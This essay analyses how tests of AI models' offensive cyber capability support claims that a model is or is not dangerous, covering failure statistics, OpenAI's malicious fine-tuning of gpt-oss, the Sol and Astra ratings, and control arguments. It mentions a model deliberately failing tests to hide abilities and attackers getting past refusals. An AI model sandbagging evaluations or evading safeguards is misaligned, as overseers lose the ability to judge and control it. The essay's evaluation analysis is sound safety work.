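Let $\theta$ be the share of real attacks that would succeed. Let $q$ be the share of test runs that the attacker's best agent would pass, $p$ the share that the testers' agent would pass in the long run, and $u$ the highest value of $p$ that the test results leave plausible. The first three premises then give

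$$\theta \leq q \leq p \leq u$$

and the last one keeps this true until somebody repeats the test. If $u$ is low enough, the attack isn't a serious danger.

Suppose an attacker's best agent would pass 20% of runs on an undefended range but succeed against only 2% of companies with a security team. Testers with an equally good agent would measure about 20%, which is far too high as an estimate of success against those companies but still correct as an upper bound. If a broken scaffold made the testers' agent fail every run, they would measure zero and might wrongly conclude that the attack was impossible. Weak elicitation therefore invalidates the step from $q$ to $p$, whereas an easy target only makes $\theta$ smaller than $q$, as the argument requires.

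A claim that a model is dangerous needs the opposite premises. The test must be at least as hard as the real attack, and the agent must have had only what an attacker would also have.

| Error in the test | Claim that the model is not dangerous | Claim that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Broken scaffold, missing tools or low token cap | Can make it false | Can't make it false |
| Target harder than the real one | Can make it false | Can't make it false |
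| Target easier than the real one | Can't make it false | Can make it false |
| Help that an attacker would lack | Can't make it false | Can make it false |

A test target that is too easy can prevent a developer from proving that a safe model is safe. Suppose society could tolerate a 2% success rate but not a 20% one. Testers who measured 20% on an undefended range could not argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, even if its success rate against real, defended targets were only 2%.

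Clymer and colleagues divide the argument differently. A red team (people who look for weaknesses by acting as attackers) first lists the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model. It then designs simpler "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out those plans either. The developer trains the model on these tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out the model's abilities, that the model won't acquire the missing skill while in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking up plans.

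Clymer and colleagues expect this last point to be hard to justify, because no red team will think of every plan or find the best scaffold for each task. Their list has no separate premise about luck, but one is needed when there are few runs.

### How many failures rule out luck?

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance that it fails all of $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of $n$ straight failures is

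$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all ten test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%. This limit is one-sided, which is usual when only the highest plausible rate matters; a two-sided interval would reach 31%. Ten failures therefore don't rule out a success rate of 26%, at which an attacker who tried ten more times would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

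| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in ten more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

Testers would need about 584 failures in a row to put the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at no more than 5%. At about $85 a run, the price AISI gave for Claude Opus 4.6 on its ranges, the tokens would cost about $50,000. A government could afford that for a few important tests, but not for every model on every range.

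Repeated runs alone can't show that a model meets a very low risk threshold. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that a model causes a catastrophe over its whole period of use. Showing that even a single attempt has less than a 0.1% chance of success would take about 3,000 failures with no successes, and many people might make attempts while the model is in use.

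The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a missing software package makes the agent fail every time, a thousand failures contain no more information about its skill than one. The same problem arises when testers want to generalise to other networks. Suppose a model always succeeds against 20% of companies' networks and never against the rest. Testers who built a range like one of the other 80% would record only failures, however many runs they made.

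How far an agent gets in its failed runs can be better evidence of its capability than its score of zero. If one agent never gets past the first step in ten runs, and another reaches the last step every time but then runs out of tokens, both score zero. The first is probably much further from success, while a small improvement in elicitation could let the second succeed.

When a model fails every run, any error in its measured success rate must be an underestimate, because the true rate can't be below zero. Testers can therefore ignore anything that made the test too easy, such as a planted path, a leaked password or the lack of defenders, and look only for what held the agent back or made the target unusually hard.

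### GPT-5.6 Sol's failures

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", the top level of its risk classification, for cybersecurity. In its safety assessment, OpenAI said that Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports that in tests against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and useful components but never produced a full working exploit by itself. This inability argument covers only the model working alone, and a skilled attacker might have been able to assemble the pieces Sol found.

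AISI later tested Sol on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and Sol did not solve it in any attempt. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, but how well it supports the claim depends on the target. Zero Energy was an easier target than a well-run company because it had no security team and a faulty router let the agents in, so Sol's failure is some evidence that it couldn't have broken into a well-run company alone. It is much weaker evidence about a small firm with forgotten machines and default passwords, which could be easier to attack than Zero Energy.

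Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Sol's success rates as low, but each success compromised a real product that is current and commonly used. Sol also discovered several previously unknown flaws in real targets. Irregular didn't think Sol had crossed a new threshold, because GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws. Sol's successes refute a broad claim that it can't attack real systems, but they are compatible with OpenAI's narrower claim about complete attacks on hardened systems.

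The premise about the agent's strength is doubtful. AISI accepted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* also reports that the company trained Sol further to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, which did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. Sol's scores were therefore lower than OpenAI could achieve by training it further. The same training requires access to Sol's weights, so this matters more for a claim about people who steal the model than for one about ordinary users.

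A model capable of a task can also fail every attempt by chance. If AISI gave Sol 12 attempts, as many as each Astra model had, Sol's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

A developer can handle the premise that nothing will strengthen the agent by testing each new version separately, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model came out in August, about six weeks after OpenAI first announced Sol, and OpenAI again found it below Critical before launch, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). Clymer and colleagues likewise recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. Retesting is harder when an outsider builds a new scaffold, because the developer may not hear about it.

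### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

In 2025, before releasing the weights of its model gpt-oss, OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt to match the strongest attacker. Attackers can train a downloaded model to stop refusing and to do harm, so testing only the released version would reveal little about what they could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI carried out this "malicious fine-tuning" itself.

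They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. Then they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They gave it a command line, hacking tools and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

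The hacking results hardly changed. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below those of OpenAI's o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Copying successful solutions from another model, or choosing the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical on a private copy of some software, but probably not against a live company.

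The five simulated networks were easy enough that Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve them all. Easy targets and hard-working testers suit an inability argument because they support its premises about both the target and the agent.

The premise about the agent is still doubtful. The model wasted time on slow commands, formatted tool calls badly and gave up too early, and a better scaffold or an attentive person could fix some of these problems. Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffold as a limitation. A skilled attacker could also supply hints, so the zeros apply only to an agent working unaided.

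The training method is another source of doubt. Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions. They consider a failure of reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability, partly because a model that never completes a task earns no rewards and may learn nothing from trying. OpenAI did test supervised fine-tuning, with solutions from a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement, but that result is strong evidence only about the methods those solutions used.

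Malicious fine-tuning made more difference in biology, partly because the original model had refused many questions. The trained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. They hadn't given the rival models the same malicious training, so they probably understated what those models could do. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so correcting it would strengthen the argument that gpt-oss adds little risk.

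The finding was soon of limited use for judging AI in general because newer models were more capable. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Open models also improved. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model when it came out, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

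Gpt-oss may still be as weak at hacking as OpenAI found, but an attacker can now choose a much better open model. Wallace and colleagues also foresaw that if every developer shows only that its model adds little to what is already available, a long series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite claim, that a model is dangerous, when it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

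OpenAI's most relevant evidence came from experts directing Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an exploit that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control.

Weak elicitation couldn't have made this claim false, because using a poor scaffold or stopping some runs early would only have led the experts to underestimate Astra. The usual sources of overstatement don't fully apply either, because nobody had planted the flaws and Astra couldn't have memorised exploits for unpublished flaws. A few verified exploits are also enough to rule out luck as the explanation, though they don't show how often Astra would succeed.

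It is still unclear how much the experts helped and whether the tested systems count as "many". If the experts chose promising parts of the code or steered Astra away from dead ends, the results overstate what it does without human intervention. The results also cover only one browser and one operating system, although OpenAI considered other tests as well. AISI's later results on Zero Energy support the rating under the second condition, but the reservations about the faulty router and missing defenders still apply.

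In August, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, because early tests suggested that the model might be Critical. This was reasonable despite the incomplete evidence, since a company that waits for proof of danger will release some dangerous models before it finds that proof.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review "risk cases", which argue that a model is dangerous, alongside safety cases. A developer has an interest in ignoring signs of weak elicitation, while whoever writes the risk case would have a reason to look for them.

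### Can testing ever establish an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give only lower bounds on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test and 71% on a single attempt with a new scaffold.

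That example is a strong reason not to trust low scores, but a model whose score rises to 71% on a test isn't necessarily dangerous, because the test may be much easier than any serious attack. A safety claim depends on the gap in difficulty between the hardest task the model can do and the easiest task that would cause serious harm. If that gap is large, even a big elicitation error may leave the conclusion unchanged.

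A model can also go suddenly from failing at a dangerous task to succeeding. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may be able to do most parts of the task and learn the missing part from information it finds during the attempt. A model that narrowly fails at every part could look safe and still be close to succeeding.

Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by people. Testers needn't find everything a model could do if they can get more out of it than any attacker. A developer can test a version that doesn't refuse, and train it for the task, while an outsider can use only the public service. But this advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably get more out of a model than amateurs, but perhaps not more than a hostile state. They also considered the tests of 2024 too weak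 to justify a claim about misuse, though stronger tests might in principle.

OpenAI had an advantage over most attackers when it tested gpt-oss because it used its own best training methods. That advantage shrinks as other people develop equally good methods, so a claim that a downloadable model is not dangerous gets weaker over time, even if nobody changes the model.

The exception doesn't cover a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Such a model could deliberately fail the test, then use abilities that no tester had brought out. Training it on worked solutions might expose the deception, but only for tasks where people can supply the solutions. An argument that a model is incapable of something is therefore strongest when it covers only a named group of attackers with limited resources, and weakest when it claims the model could never do it.

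Another error is for a company to list a model's scores on several tests and declare the model safe without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. If the model does as well as human experts, readers need to know why that isn't dangerous. If it does badly, they need to know enough about the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts to judge whether the developer tried hard enough. Without a threshold set in advance, the company can dismiss every high score as a sign that the test was too easy, so the tests can never show that a model is dangerous.

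### Capability is only one part of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to treating a high score as direct evidence of danger. Risk also depends on how often attackers would use the model and how much harm each use would cause. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection.

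In phishing, criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing attacks in 2023, although language models write convincing emails and ChatGPT had come out in late 2022. Another group saw attacks fall sharply after a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that getting addresses was a greater obstacle than writing the emails. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people answer them. Tests of how well a model writes could therefore greatly overstate how much it helps these criminals.

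This objection mainly weakens claims that a model is dangerous, but it can also weaken claims that a model is safe. If $N$ people try an attack and each succeeds with probability $\theta$, the expected number of successes is

$$N \times \theta$$

Suppose a model fails 1,000 test attempts in a row. Its success rate is probably no higher than 0.3%, but criminals who made 10,000 attempts could still carry out 30 successful attacks. A cheap model with a low success rate might do more harm than an expensive one with a high rate, because more people would use it.

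The evidence on phishing is also old. The Straits Times reports that by December 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget describes an AI-assisted attack that disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Some of these attacks might have succeeded without AI, but it is no longer safe to assume the low adoption that Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw.

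### The cost of a false alarm

Overstating a model's danger can also do harm, because the developer may keep the model from people who need it. OpenAI's ordinary version of Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive security requests, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only vetted professionals can use. Attackers would make many of the same requests, so these figures don't measure how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said Hugging Face staff couldn't use the leading models while responding to an attack on their own systems. OpenAI has since created a less restricted access tier for defenders.

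How cautious a developer should be depends on the relative costs. Let $C$ be the cost of needlessly restricting a harmless model and $L$ the loss from releasing a dangerous one without restrictions. If restrictions would prevent the whole loss, they are worth imposing when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C + L}$$

If wrongly clearing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a harmless one, restriction is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%. A developer could then be 90% sure that a model was harmless and still be right to restrict it. If wrongly clearing the model does only twice as much harm, the threshold is about 33%. Understating a model's capability is therefore the worse error when the possible harm is catastrophic, but it may be no worse than overstating it when the harm is minor.

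The formula also shows why a test that is far too easy can lead to needless restrictions. If nearly every model passes, a pass barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous, and a developer that restricts every model that passes will restrict many that are not dangerous.

### When the model passes the easy test

An easy test supports the claim that a model is not dangerous only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the developer has to use a harder test, which is more likely to be harder than some real attacks. A model that takes over an undefended simulated network but fails on a defended one may be unable to attack a bank, yet it could still rob a firm with no security staff. As models improve, a failure is reassuring for fewer potential victims.

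At some point a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, and has to argue instead that the model won't be used for harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted this change in 2024. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to turn next to control arguments, which hold that safeguards would stop an otherwise dangerous model from causing a catastrophe. OpenAI made this change within about two months. In July it said that Sol couldn't complete attacks on hardened targets. In September it said that Astra could, but that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

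A control argument still relies on testers trying and failing to get past the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten different attempts, and each independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance that at least one would get past them is about 59%. OpenAI also has software that looks for misuse and can block accounts, so getting past one refusal doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. But the claim that these layers would stop a determined attacker depends on testers having tried at least as hard and as cleverly as the attacker would.
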